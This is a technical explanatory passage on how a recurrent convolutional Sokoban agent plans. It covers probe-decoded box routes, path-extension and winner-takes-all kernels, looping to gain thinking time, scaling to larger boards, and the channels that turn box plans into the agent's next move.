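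Several paths can also grow at once. In one example, paths from the two topmost targets both extend backward at the second tick. Bush and colleagues contrast this with standard planning programs, which extend one possibility at a time. One would expect parallel growth from a convolutional network, though, because it applies the same kernels to every square at every update.

In the fourth pattern, the plan changes from an unworkable route to a workable one. In one example, the arrows after the first tick take the upper-left box down through a corridor to the central target. This route is short, but with the box in the corridor, the agent could not reach the box's left side to push it to the target. The agent would also be cut off from the lower-left box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows in the corridor disappear and a longer route around the corridor appears.

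Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" such a plan is infeasible, and they take the change as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The maps show only that one set of arrows replaces another. In the other four examples, the first route requires a push the agent could not make, which the network might detect from the walls near the box. The corridor route also requires an impossible push, in addition to blocking the way to another box, so the example does not show that the network took the blocked path into account.

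In the fifth pattern, the plan initially leads two boxes to the same target. For the first three ticks of one level, the arrows lead both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, the only one the upper-left box can reach. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box gets a new route to one of the targets at the top. Conflicts like this are likely if each path grows separately, because a path can reach a target before anything marks it as taken.

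The network does not always resolve the conflict. On one level from the medium training set, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent push a box onto a target, remove it, put a second box on the same target, and repeat this indefinitely. They compare the failure to Sussman's anomaly, a problem from 1973 on which planning programs that work on one goal at a time fail because they undo one goal while achieving the next. They describe such cases as rare.

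A probe could make a path seem to grow when it does not. An arrow appears on a square only when the probe scores a direction higher than NEVER. If the signal for a whole route strengthened at the same time but was always strongest near the box, the arrows would still appear one after another, starting at the box.

The channels provide a check because researchers can read them without a threshold. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues followed L1H17 (pushes down) and L1H13 (pushes right) on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. At the second tick, parts of both routes were visible, and the two channels were about equally active on the box's square. The routes then grew from both ends. By the sixth tick, the plan had settled on pushing the box down first, and the paths stopped growing at about the eighth.

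The same paper describes a 20×20 level where a path growing backward from the target reached a fork, continued straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The path then weakened back towards the fork, and a path along the other branch eventually connected to the box. Both examples match the patterns that Bush and colleagues found with probes, and the kernels that lengthen and weaken the paths help explain why. Each example comes from a single level that the researchers chose to show a particular mechanism.

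Mistakes in the decoded plans may be part of the same process. On the boards where Bush and colleagues drew complete plans, the wrong arrows in other layers almost always disappeared at later steps. Sometimes a wrong arrow appeared briefly in one layer of an otherwise correct plan. The researchers suspect that many of these are unfinished or alternative plans, though a probe error on a single square would look the same.

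### Levels with altered walls, boxes or agents

In another set of handmade levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step, on the route that the arrows showed. In one level, the arrows first led straight down from the central box to the central target. Over the next few steps after the wall was added, they changed to a route left, down and right. The plan adapted in all five examples.

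The network adapted less reliably when the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route. In one level, the decoded plan initially moved the upper-left box up, right and down to its target. After the wall was removed, the plan moved the box straight right. The plan switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. The researchers conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones.

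The timing of the change may also matter. The plan adapted in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, but a route that has been in place longer might well be harder to replace. In the other network, channels for different directions suppress one another at a square, so a strong existing route would hold back a new one. Adding a wall is different because it breaks the existing route.

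The arrows also connected boxes to targets in five levels with more boxes than in training (five or six, with as many targets). They did the same in five levels with no agent, although the network had never trained on such levels and its moves could have no effect. The network therefore does not need the agent's position to start a box route, which fits the researchers' view that it plans mainly in terms of boxes. However, a route may be impossible to follow if the agent cannot get behind the box.

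In some of the levels without an agent, the network formed a plan and then lost it after many steps, until the probe showed no arrows. Bush and colleagues do not explain why. Long waits can also harm the network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues, which solves one level from a public collection after up to 16 thinking steps but fails after 32 or more. The board rarely stays the same for long during training, so the networks may never have learned to preserve a finished plan while nothing happens.

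### Longer corridors need more ticks

If paths grow a little at each tick, a plan that depends on a distant square should take longer to form. Bush and colleagues tested this with handmade levels similar to the Cutoff levels, where the obvious first push blocks the corridor to a second box and target. They designed eight such levels and made versions of each with corridors of four lengths. For each length, they recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels:

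| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper gives the second length as 6 when it describes the levels and as 4 when it reports this result. The even spacing of the other lengths suggests that 6 is right. It also counts 80 levels of each length, although eight designs in eight orientations would make 64.)

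Each extra step of three ticks is enough for about four more squares of corridor, or about 1.3 squares per tick. The rate is rough because it comes from four corridor lengths and the agent can wait only for whole steps.

The delay is longer than the network needs to carry information across the board. The nine layer updates in a single step can carry information across the 8×8 board, even through walls, and pool-and-inject is faster still. A corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit on the board, so its far end is never more than seven squares from its entrance horizontally or vertically. The delay grows with the length of the corridor, which suggests that the computation follows the corridor square by square.

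The decoded plans are consistent with this. Bush and colleagues drew the agent's planned path on five of the levels with the longest corridors. At the end of the first step, the path led straight into the near box, so the agent would have pushed that box onto the target and blocked the corridor. During the later thinking steps, another path extended from the far box back towards the mouth of the corridor. Once that path reached the target at the mouth, the arrow on the near box's square changed direction, so that the agent would push the box out of the way. The agent solved all five levels with thinking steps and none without them.

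These levels are better evidence than the earlier blocked-route examples that distant consequences affect the plan. Nothing near the first box makes the tempting push impossible, so the network has to account for the far end of the corridor. The agent edit in the second layer on the Cutoff levels also supports this order of events, since it succeeded by writing in only the last arrow of such a returning path.

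### Walking in loops

Outside such tests, the agent often has enough time to plan on ordinary levels while it walks to the first box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent takes more than six steps on average to put its first box on a target, which is at least 18 ticks. Its four actions are all moves, so it cannot choose to stand still, but if it needs more time, it can walk in one of its small loops.

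They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, counting overlapping ones as one. Most began in the first five steps. To test whether the loops help the network plan, they compared each step in a loop with a step at the same point in a randomly chosen episode where the agent was not looping. These are the results for the box plan on hard levels:

| | In loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start of the loop, or at the matching step (%) | 51.1 ± 1.5 | 68.1 ± 1.5 |
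| Change in F1 per step (percentage points) | +0.96 ± 0.15 | +0.60 ± 0.15 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent thus tends to start a loop when its plan is unusually poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster during the loop. On medium levels, the gain per step was 1.40 points in loops and 0.84 outside them.

The plan may improve faster during a loop only because it starts out worse and has more room to improve. On the hard levels, F1 was about 49 points short of perfect at the start of a loop and 32 points short at the matching steps, and in both cases the remaining gap shrank by about 2% per step. Every step has three ticks, whether or not the agent is in a loop, so there is no reason in the design to expect faster planning during one. A loop could still help by delaying the first push until the plan is better.

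In a more direct test, researchers waited until the agent was about to begin a loop of N steps, then made it take N thinking steps without moving instead. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of the work (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reports that 82% of the loops then disappeared. In at least 60% of the levels, the agent's next 30 or more moves matched those it had originally made after the loop. Thirty steps is the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels, so in most cases the loop seems to have only given the network more time to think.

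Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could choose to stand still. The penalty was 0.1 points for each move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for standing still, depending on the network. Agents with a smaller penalty for standing still did so more often, but the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still was about the same or slightly lower. This suggests that the agents needed a certain amount of time and took it in whichever way carried the smallest penalty. However, the networks differed in skill, solving between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

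Some loops serve no planning purpose. After making a level unsolvable, the agent often walks in loops until time runs out, so the researchers excluded loops after the last box placement when they compared these networks. They also think a small share of the other loops are accidental, which would explain why some remain even after the agent has had time to plan.

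## How the weights start, extend and remove paths

Maps of the decoded plan show that paths grow from boxes and targets, but not why. Taufeeque and colleagues traced most of this growth to a few kinds of kernel in the network's weights, which are fixed after training. At every tick, these kernels add to the marks in the path channels or subtract from them.

### The first marks

The encoder's two convolutions have no nonlinear step between them or after them, and each gate then applies its own kernel to the result. Several linear operations in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the three kernels combine into one. Write $W_{E1}$ and $W_{E2}$ for the encoder's kernels and $W_{g,1}$ for the kernel that gate $g$ applies to the encoded observation. The combined kernel is:

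$$W_{g,\text{obs}} = W_{g,1} * W_{E2} * W_{E1}$$

Two 4×4 kernels and one 3×3 kernel combine into a 9×9 kernel. This kernel gives the direct effect that each colour value up to about four squares away has on the gate, except for small errors near the edge of the board.

In the box-movement channels, these combined kernels start paths. A channel for pushes to the right becomes active on squares just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target, so the path can grow forward from the box and backward from the target. The details vary between channels. In the $o$ gate, the kernel for L0H17 (pushes right) starts paths only on the squares of the box and the agent. The kernels for two long-term channels, L0H20 and L0H23, respond to an agent or a target some squares away in a particular direction.

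A linear kernel adds up separate contributions from single squares, so it cannot make the contribution from a box depend on whether a wall is in the way. Walls are also black in the input, so their colour values are all zero and add nothing to the sum. The network has to detect them from the absence of the floor's colour. Some of the first marks therefore probably land on squares that the box cannot reach, and later updates have to remove them.

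### Extending a path by one square

The kernels that read the hidden state add the rest of the path. Suppose a channel marks B2 with a push down. That push would move the box to B3, and the box might well continue down, so a forward kernel adds a down mark on B3. The box may also have come from B1, so a backward kernel adds a down mark there. Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan-extension kernels.

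Turn kernels pass a mark to a channel for another direction. A down mark on B2 can produce a right mark on B3, because the box may turn right there. It can also produce a right mark on A2, because the agent may have pushed the box right from A2 to B2. One 3×3 kernel from the down channel to the right channel can do both, since it has a separate weight for each neighbouring square.

The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a path normally continues straight and turns only where it can't go straight. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the turns appear near walls or next to squares marked for a perpendicular direction.

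These kernels encode how a box moves, but they contain no check that the agent can get behind the box to push it. Paths tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The kernels do not fully explain this tendency, and the researchers do not know what causes it.

A toy example in one row shows how the two ends of a path support each other. All its numbers are invented, and it leaves out the gates. The agent is on square 1, a box is on square 2 and the target is on square 7, so the ideal channel for pushes to the right marks squares 2 to 6. At each update, the new value on a square is the sum of three terms:

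- 0.4 times the old value on the square to its left (forward extension)
- 0.4 times the old value on the square to its right (backward extension)
- an input from the observation, which is +1 on the box's square and on the square before the target, −0.4 on the agent's square and on the target, and 0 elsewhere

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. Starting from an empty row, the channel develops like this:

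| Update | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| After many | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 |

The two halves meet on square 4 at the third update, and the marks in the middle then keep getting stronger. On a long row without a target, each mark would settle at half the value of the one before it, giving 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 on squares 3 to 5. A path from a box to a target is therefore much stronger than one that doesn't reach a target, although the rule includes no check for whether the path is complete.

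### Stopping the path and deleting finished moves

Extension kernels would extend a path through walls and past targets if nothing opposed them. In the toy example, the −0.4 on the target exactly cancels the 0.4 that arrives from square 6. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in the $o$ gate of L1H13, a channel that marks pushes to the right. One of the gate's inputs is L0H17, which marks the same pushes in the first layer. The extension kernels spread L0H17's finished path one square too far at each end, and negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancel the excess. Similar contributions stop paths at walls and at squares next to boxes.

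The network also has to remove each push from the plan once the agent has made it, and does so using the observation that arrives at the first tick of the next step. The combined kernels of the path channels contain filters for the agent, boxes or targets, often with the opposite sign to the channel's marks. When the agent appears on a new square, the agent filter therefore cancels the mark for the move just made.

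This works for pushes because the agent always ends a push on the square that the box has just left. If the agent in the toy example pushes the box to square 3, the agent ends on square 2. The observation now subtracts 0.4 there instead of adding 1, and the mark falls from 1 to 0 in one update. The next push, from square 3, still sends 0.4 backward, but the agent's presence cancels it. The network thus uses largely the same mechanism to stop a path and to delete a finished move.

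The agent may also walk over a square from which it will later push a box. The filter cannot distinguish this visit from a finished push, so it should weaken the mark for the later push too. The mark's neighbours might restore it after the agent moves on, or it might survive in a channel with a weaker agent filter. The paper does not examine this case.

### Choosing between two equal routes

Extension often produces more than one route for a box. The short-term channels for these routes compete through kernels that connect different directions. On average, activity for one direction reduces activity for the other directions on the same square and increases its own through these kernels. The sigmoid in the $j$ gate amplifies the effect. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The long-term channels do not take part, so they can still hold a push planned for later while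 a different push wins in the short-term channels.

Such a mechanism can turn a small difference between two directions into the largest possible one within a few updates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each direction's new value is twice its own old value minus the other direction's old value, limited to between 0 and 1 as before. If down starts at 0.50 and right at 0.48, the next values are 0.52 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.40, then 0.76 and 0.22, and finally 1 and 0.

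Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on the level with two equally good routes, where the box can go down and then right or right and then down. These are the stages, with ticks counted from the start of the level:

| Tick | State of the down and right channels | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Second | parts of both routes are visible, and the channels are about equally active on the box's square | combined encoder kernels |
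| Third to fifth | both routes grow from both ends | linear and turn kernels |
| Sixth | down has won on the box's square | winner-takes-all |
| Eighth | the paths stop growing | negative contributions at targets and obstacles |

The two routes are equally long, so something unrelated to the puzzle has to break the tie. In this network, the kernels through which a direction reinforces itself are stronger for down than for right, so the box goes down first. A network with slightly different weights might have sent it right first.

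The two routes share only the box's square, so direct competition between them has to happen there. Once the right mark on that square is negative, the forward kernel can carry the negative value along the rest of the losing route.

To test this explanation, the researchers set all the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, and the network could not settle on one. This is good evidence that those kernels select the route, although the edit presumably also removed the turn kernels between the two directions. Both routes can form without turn kernels on this level because each consists of two straight stretches, one starting at the box and the other ending at the target. The test therefore doesn't show whether winner-takes-all works the same way on routes with more bends.

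The mechanism also explains why the network usually finds the shortest route. Each update extends a path by one square, so a shorter route tends to connect first, and the complete path then suppresses competing paths. In one test, the researchers wrote two partial routes into the hidden state, and the longer one won after linear extension carried a stronger activation along it to the target.

Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can sometimes change which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. Taufeeque and colleagues list this among the behaviours they cannot explain. The winner-takes-all mechanism may cause some of it, because it magnifies small differences whatever their source.

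### Backing out of a dead end

Extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, which lets the network abandon a path. Suppose the toy rule allows values down to −1. A path starts with a value of 1 on one square, extends over two more, and then meets a wall square held at −1. The wall changes the values at which the two squares settle from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.29 and −0.29, so the path loses its last square and weakens on the one before.

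Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 level with three marked squares, D1, D2 and D3. By the fourth tick, one path was growing forward from the box and another backward from the target. The backward path reached a fork at D1, where it could continue up or turn left. Because it was growing opposite to the box's direction of travel, continuing up would add marks for pushes down, and turning left would add marks for pushes right.

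The linear kernel's larger weights made the down marks much stronger than the right marks, so the path continued to D2. There it hit a wall and turned, and L2H9, a long-term channel, held marks for pushes to the right. The path then hit another wall at D3.

At the 17th tick, the $o$ gate of L2H9 was strongly negative on the wall squares around D3. This gate uses a tanh, so it can reverse the sign of the cell state, and here that reversal produced a negative mark at D3.

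The forward kernel of L2H9 then carried the negative value from D3 back towards D2. The path had grown backward, so the way out of the dead end ran in the direction of the box's pushes, which is the direction the forward kernel covers. As the path weakened, the down marks at D1 weakened too, which let the right marks there take over. The new branch grew until it joined the path from the box. The slides show the successful route at the 29th tick, four steps after they show the dead end.

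*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short post about work at FAR.AI in February 2023, describes a simpler forerunner of this mechanism, in which a network fills dead ends with negative values. If all the values arriving at an intersection are negative, the network makes the intersection negative too and continues filling, but a single positive value makes the intersection positive. According to the post, this result started the research on the Sokoban network.

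To test whether the negative values at the wall caused the retreat, the researchers replaced them with their absolute values. The path did not retreat. At the tick when the unedited network had found the right route, the edited network's plan still went straight through the wall.

They then ran a larger test on moves from 512 levels. They looked for places where a mark in the plan lost more than half its strength in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value in the path channel. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the mark no longer weakened:

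| Channels | Drops prevented (%) |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1 ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9 ± 3.3 |

The researchers attribute the gap to other uses of negative values in short-term channels. These values also come from winner-takes-all and from rules of thumb that keep boxes out of positions from which they can't reach a target. Plans in long-term channels are for later moves, so a negative value there is more likely to come from a failed path. They expect that filtering out the other cases would raise the short-term figure, but they did not filter them out. Deleted moves may also contribute to the gap. When the agent makes a push, the new observation cancels the mark, and changing a neighbouring square may not prevent that.

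The widths of the two intervals suggest about 200 long-term cases and 900 short-term ones, if the researchers treated the cases as independent. The success rate over all of them would then be about 55%, much lower than 85.1%.

Making a negative value positive is also a stronger edit than setting it to zero. In the toy example, a neighbour at −1 takes 0.4 off the mark, one at 0 changes nothing, and one at +1 adds 0.4. Some of the successes could therefore come from the added support, even where the negative value was not the main cause of the drop. Setting the value to zero would have been a cleaner test. Because the test covered only cases with a negative neighbour, it shows how often that neighbour mattered, but not how many abandoned paths disappear this way.

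### Why several layers and channels help

The three layers update one after another within a tick, so each layer can extend a path that the layer below has just lengthened. With suitable channels in every layer, a path could grow at each end by three squares per tick, or nine per step.

According to the paper, paths on the level with D1 to D3 extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target "within the first four steps". The map it cites comes from the fourth tick, so "steps" probably means ticks. Four ticks contain 12 layer updates, and the 9×9 kernels supply the first few squares, so the paths grew more slowly than the design allows. They still grew faster than the roughly 1.3 squares per tick that corridor tests suggested for Bush and colleagues' network, though the corridor levels also required that network to change its first push.

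Speed explains why a direction needs channels in several layers, but not why some directions have two short-term channels in the same layer. In the second layer, L1H17 and L1H19 both mark pushes down, and L1H11 and L1H27 both mark pushes to the left. That layer has no box-movement channel for pushes up, although the combined-path channel L1H8 covers some of them. The other reason the researchers give, separate storage for near and distant pushes, does not explain the pairs either, because both channels in each pair are short-term. Training may have spread one function over two channels.

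### Running the network on larger boards

The kernels work on a board of any size, but the final layers accept only a 10×10 board. To run the network on larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers in 2024 with a small action probe. For each of the four moves, a linear probe reads the third layer's hidden state at every square and gives a score for that move. The researchers combined the scores over the whole board, using their mean, their maximum and the share of squares with a positive score. With $p_a$ for the scores of move $a$ and $b_a$ for a constant, the total is approximately:

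$$s_a = 1.21\,\mathrm{mean}(p_a) - 0.06\,\max(p_a) + 0.21\,\mathrm{share}(p_a > 0) + b_a$$

The agent makes the move with the highest total. The action probe has only 135 parameters. The researchers fitted it to reproduce those layers' choices on 3,000 levels, and it matched them 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels.

With this probe, the network solved many levels unlike any in its training, some with three to four times the area and number of boxes. From a public collection of levels, it solved:

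| Size of level | Solved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 squares in either dimension | 221 | 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 squares in one dimension | 38 | 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 squares in both dimensions | 64 | 484 | 13% |

These successes show that the kernels can build useful plans on boards much larger than those in training. The failures are harder to interpret because the action probe disagrees with the original layers on about one move in five, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The collection also contains levels that the researchers found difficult, so the lower success rates on larger boards may not be due to size alone.

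A simpler test used zig-zag levels, which can be made any size and require the agent to take boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15×15, with five lanes, and failed from 16×16 on, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, the agent pushed boxes through some of the lanes, but the network could not find the rest of the path.

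### Fading and stronger weights

The later work on the channels shows that the network fails on large levels because each extension passes on a weaker mark, which makes a path fade as it gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the level with D1 to D3, the original network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart, so training did not require kernels strong enough for longer distances.

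This range does not limit the length of the routes that the network can complete. A path through five lanes of a 15×15 level must be much longer than 15 squares. The network can probably complete it because the first marks move with the box, so the plan can grow further from each new position.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to fix the fading by strengthening the kernels that read the hidden state. In each gate, they multiplied the kernels for the layer below and for the layer's own previous state by a factor $\lambda$, and left the input from the observation unchanged:

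$$z_g = W_{g,1} * e + \lambda\,(W_{g,2} * h_{\text{below}} + W_{g,3} * h_{\text{old}}) + b_g$$

With a factor of 1.2 and no further training, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved the level with D1 to D3 on boards up to 40×40, whereas the original network solved it at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40. On much larger boards, the plan faded again.

A larger factor carries paths further but makes the network unreliable. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and could not back out to try other paths, while the values on other squares changed rapidly and randomly at every step. (In the ICLR version of the paper, the main text credits the factor of 1.4 with solving this level. The appendix gives 1.2, and a figure shows the plan getting stuck at 1.4, so 1.2 seems to be correct.)

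The toy example behaves in a similar way. On a long row without a target, its two weights of 0.4 let each mark settle at half the value of the one before. Here are the results with stronger weights:

| Factor | Each weight | Marks on a long row | Value 10 squares from the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | each half the previous one | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | each three-quarters of the previous one | 0.056 |
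| 1.4 | 0.56 | grow to the limit | 1 |

At 1.4, a mark with two equally strong neighbours receives 1.12 times its own value at every update. A long path can then sustain itself even if the box that started it disappears. The negative input at a wall stays the same size while the support from neighbouring marks grows, so a wrong path becomes hard to remove. The same may have happened in the real network, although the toy model does not reproduce that network's chaotic behaviour.

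The success at 1.2 supports the fading explanation, because the researchers predicted the remedy from it. But the edit also strengthened winner-takes-all and every other connection between hidden-state channels, so the result does not show that the plan-extension kernels alone were too weak. The researchers got worse results when they strengthened only the kernels of the path channels, and also when they multiplied all the network's weights by a factor.

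### Average patterns and individual kernels

The clean patterns in the paper's diagrams of linear extension, turns and winner-takes-all are averages over groups of kernels. Most individual kernels do not show the ideal pattern. Each channel has 256 kernels, because each of its four gates takes input from 64 hidden-state channels, 32 from the layer below and 32 from its own layer. Some of these kernels combine several functions, and others have no obvious function.

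The averages can still describe what the network does, because several channels mark the same pushes and a gate adds up their contributions. No single kernel has to contain the whole pattern. But a plain average weights every channel equally, while a channel's contribution in the network depends on how active it is. The channels also differ in sign and in how far their marks are shifted, so an average makes sense only after correcting for both.

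This spread of functions makes it hard to isolate a small set of weights that does the planning. Taufeeque and colleagues tried pruning the network and searching automatically for the connections that matter, but neither method worked well. Their strongest evidence about the weights comes from changing many kernels at once, as in the experiments on the two-route level and the larger boards, so it supports claims about the kernels' combined effect more than claims about any single kernel.

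## How box paths become the agent's next move

The network must output one of four moves at the end of every step. A map of box routes does not contain that move, because the agent may still be several squares from the nearest box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent-movement channels copy the box routes and add the steps where the agent walks without pushing a box. The grid next-action (GNA) channels then isolate the move at the agent's square, and the pooled next-action (PNA) channels spread it over the board so the final layers can read it.

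In a made-up example, a corridor one square wide runs downwards, with its squares numbered 1 to 6 from the top. The agent is on square 1, a box is on square 4 and the target is on square 6, so the agent has to walk down two squares and then push the box down two squares. The box-down channels mark squares 4 and 5.

### Copying pushes one square back

The agent stands behind the box it pushes. To push a box down from square 4, the agent has to move down from square 3, so a box-down mark on square 4 needs a matching agent-down mark on square 3. A kernel produces the agent-down marks in channel L1H18 by shifting the box-down marks from channel L1H17 up by one square. In the corridor, the box marks on squares 4 and 5 produce agent marks on squares 3 and 4.

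L1H17 marks its squares with negative numbers and L1H18 with positive ones, so the copy also has to reverse the sign. The kernel has positive weights in the $i$ and $o$ gates of L1H18 and negative weights in the $j$ and $f$ gates. Let $b$ be the value of L1H17 on the square below. With an invented weight of 2, an empty cell state and no other inputs, the update is:

$$i = o = \tanh(2b), \qquad j = \sigma(-2b), \qquad h = o\,\tanh(i\,j)$$

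| L1H17 on the square below | $i$ and $o$ | $j$ | Cell state | L1H18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (push down) | −0.92 | 0.83 | −0.77 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.8 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A negative mark makes both $i$ and $o$ negative. The $i$ gate puts negative content into the cell state, and the negative $o$ gate turns it into a positive output. These two gates alone would give the same output for $b = +0.8$, because the product of two positive numbers is also positive. The two cases need different outputs because a positive value in L1H17 counts against a push down. The $j$ gate separates them by letting in much less content when $b$ is positive. The $f$ gate also opens where L1H17 is negative, so L1H18 keeps more of its existing content there.

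The kernel's two lower corners have weights opposite in sign to the central one, which the researchers think helps the network pick one path when a box could go down through several parallel ones. Suppose two neighbouring columns have marks with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, and the corner weights are 0.4 times as large as the central one. The copies then have strengths 0.60 and 0.18, so the stronger path goes from 1.6 times as strong as the weaker one to more than 3 times. The same weights would presumably also weaken the copies when two different boxes need to go down side by side.

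The copying may explain why editing the agent-movement channels changes the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. During a push, the box channels would copy the original move back into the agent channels at the next tick.

### Filling in the walks

The corridor still has no agent marks on squares 1 and 2, because no box moves there. The agent-movement channels fill such gaps with their own forward and backward extension kernels, which resemble the box channels' kernels. A backward kernel can extend the mark on square 3 to square 2 and then to square 1, while the encoder starts another segment at the agent.

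These paths stop in different places from box paths, namely at the agent's square and at boxes. If they didn't stop at the agent's square, a path could keep growing backward past the agent, and the mark on square 1 would return once the agent had moved to square 2. If they didn't stop at boxes, a walking path could run into a box and add a push that isn't in the box plan. The agent mark on square 4, where the box stands, can still come from the copied push on square 5.

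Gaps also appear wherever a box turns. In the earlier example of a box that goes down and then right, the agent's moves around the box from B3 and A3 had no matching box marks. The agent kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues describe extend paths in straight lines, so this detour would also need kernels for turns, like those that connect the box channels.

### Isolating the move at the agent's square

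The agent-down channel now marks squares 1 to 4, but only the mark on square 1 is the next move. Each direction has one GNA channel to isolate the next move and one PNA channel to spread it:

| Move | GNA | PNA |
|---|---|---|
| Up | L2H28 | L2H29 |
| Down | L2H4 | L2H8 |
| Left | L2H23 | L2H27 |
| Right | L2H26 | L2H3 |

The GNA channels take their input from the agent-movement channels, and some of their gates subtract the box-movement channels. This subtraction removes later pushes and leaves the first push and any walking moves. When a box goes straight for several squares, the agent will walk over most of the squares that the box leaves, so the two sets of marks overlap and cancel.

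The GNA channels also receive a signal for the agent's position. It comes from L2H27, which is the PNA channel for left but has a second use. At the first tick of a step, it is negative on the agent's square and positive on squares above and to the left. Here is the calculation for the corridor, with every ideal mark counted as 1 and the position signal adding 1:

| Square | Contents | Box down | Agent down | Agent minus box | With agent's position |
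|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | floor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | floor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | floor | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold between 1 and 2 would leave only square 1 active. Two moves later, when the agent is on square 3, agent marks remain on squares 3 and 4 and box marks on squares 4 and 5. The subtraction alone then leaves only square 3 active. In the researchers' own example of a move down, the subtraction also leaves activity only at the agent's square. The network therefore needs no separate rule for pushes.

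The position signal reaches the GNA channels for all four directions, so it cannot select a direction. Each agent-movement channel selects its own direction by contributing negatively to the GNA channels for the other three. On square 1 of the corridor, the GNA channel for right would gain 1 from the position signal and lose 1 from the agent-down mark.

Most of this selection takes place in the forget gate, which matters little elsewhere in the network. A high value of $f$ at the agent's square preserves the content from the previous tick while new content arrives, so the cell state builds up there. Mean-ablating this gate did little harm, but the researchers ablated it at the first tick of each step, and the build-up depends on the gate at the second tick.

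### Spreading the move over the board

The PNA channels receive the result through pool-and-inject, which combines each channel's maximum and mean. The maximum matters more here because a single marked square barely changes the mean. If a GNA channel is 0.9 on one square of a 100-square board and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 0.9 but its mean is only 0.009. A large negative mark would not show up in the maximum, so GNA channels, unlike most others, have a reason to use positive marks.

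The third layer completes one stage per tick:

| Tick | Third layer | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| First | L2H27 marks the agent's position | square 1 |
| Second | one GNA channel becomes active at the agent's square | L2H4 on square 1 |
| Third | the matching PNA channel becomes active across the board | L2H8 on every square |

The final layers then read the PNA channels and output "down". This order fits the design, because the position signal and the pooled values each take a tick to return to the third layer. L1H18 also reads L1H17 from the previous tick. A new mark in L1H17 must therefore be present by the first tick to affect that step's move through this path, although first-layer box channels could provide a faster path.

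Pooling makes the final layers' task much easier by letting them get the GNA information from any square. They have separate weights for every position, so without pooling they would have to learn what a GNA mark means on each square where the agent might stand. Pooling also helps explain why the action probe for larger boards works fairly well with only board-wide summaries of the third layer. The network could probably have learned another solution, though, since this design can also play well without pool-and-inject.

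Pooling discards location, so if the GNA channel for right were still strongly active on a distant square, its maximum could compete with that of the correct move. The GNA channels also don't isolate the next move perfectly. One description in the paper has them active only on the agent's square, while another includes the squares of its next few moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the GNA and PNA channels are "completely responsible" for the next action, because editing either group almost always changes it. The edits show that these channels can determine the move. But the final layers also take input from the other 24 channels of the third layer, and the edits do not rule out that some of those contribute when the network runs unedited.

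### Whether the network plans for boxes first

This account suggests that the network works out the box routes and then adds the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues had guessed the same about the other network, because most mistakes in its decoded plans were on stretches where the agent was not pushing a box. If that network also copies pushes, it has to fill in these stretches without a box mark to copy.

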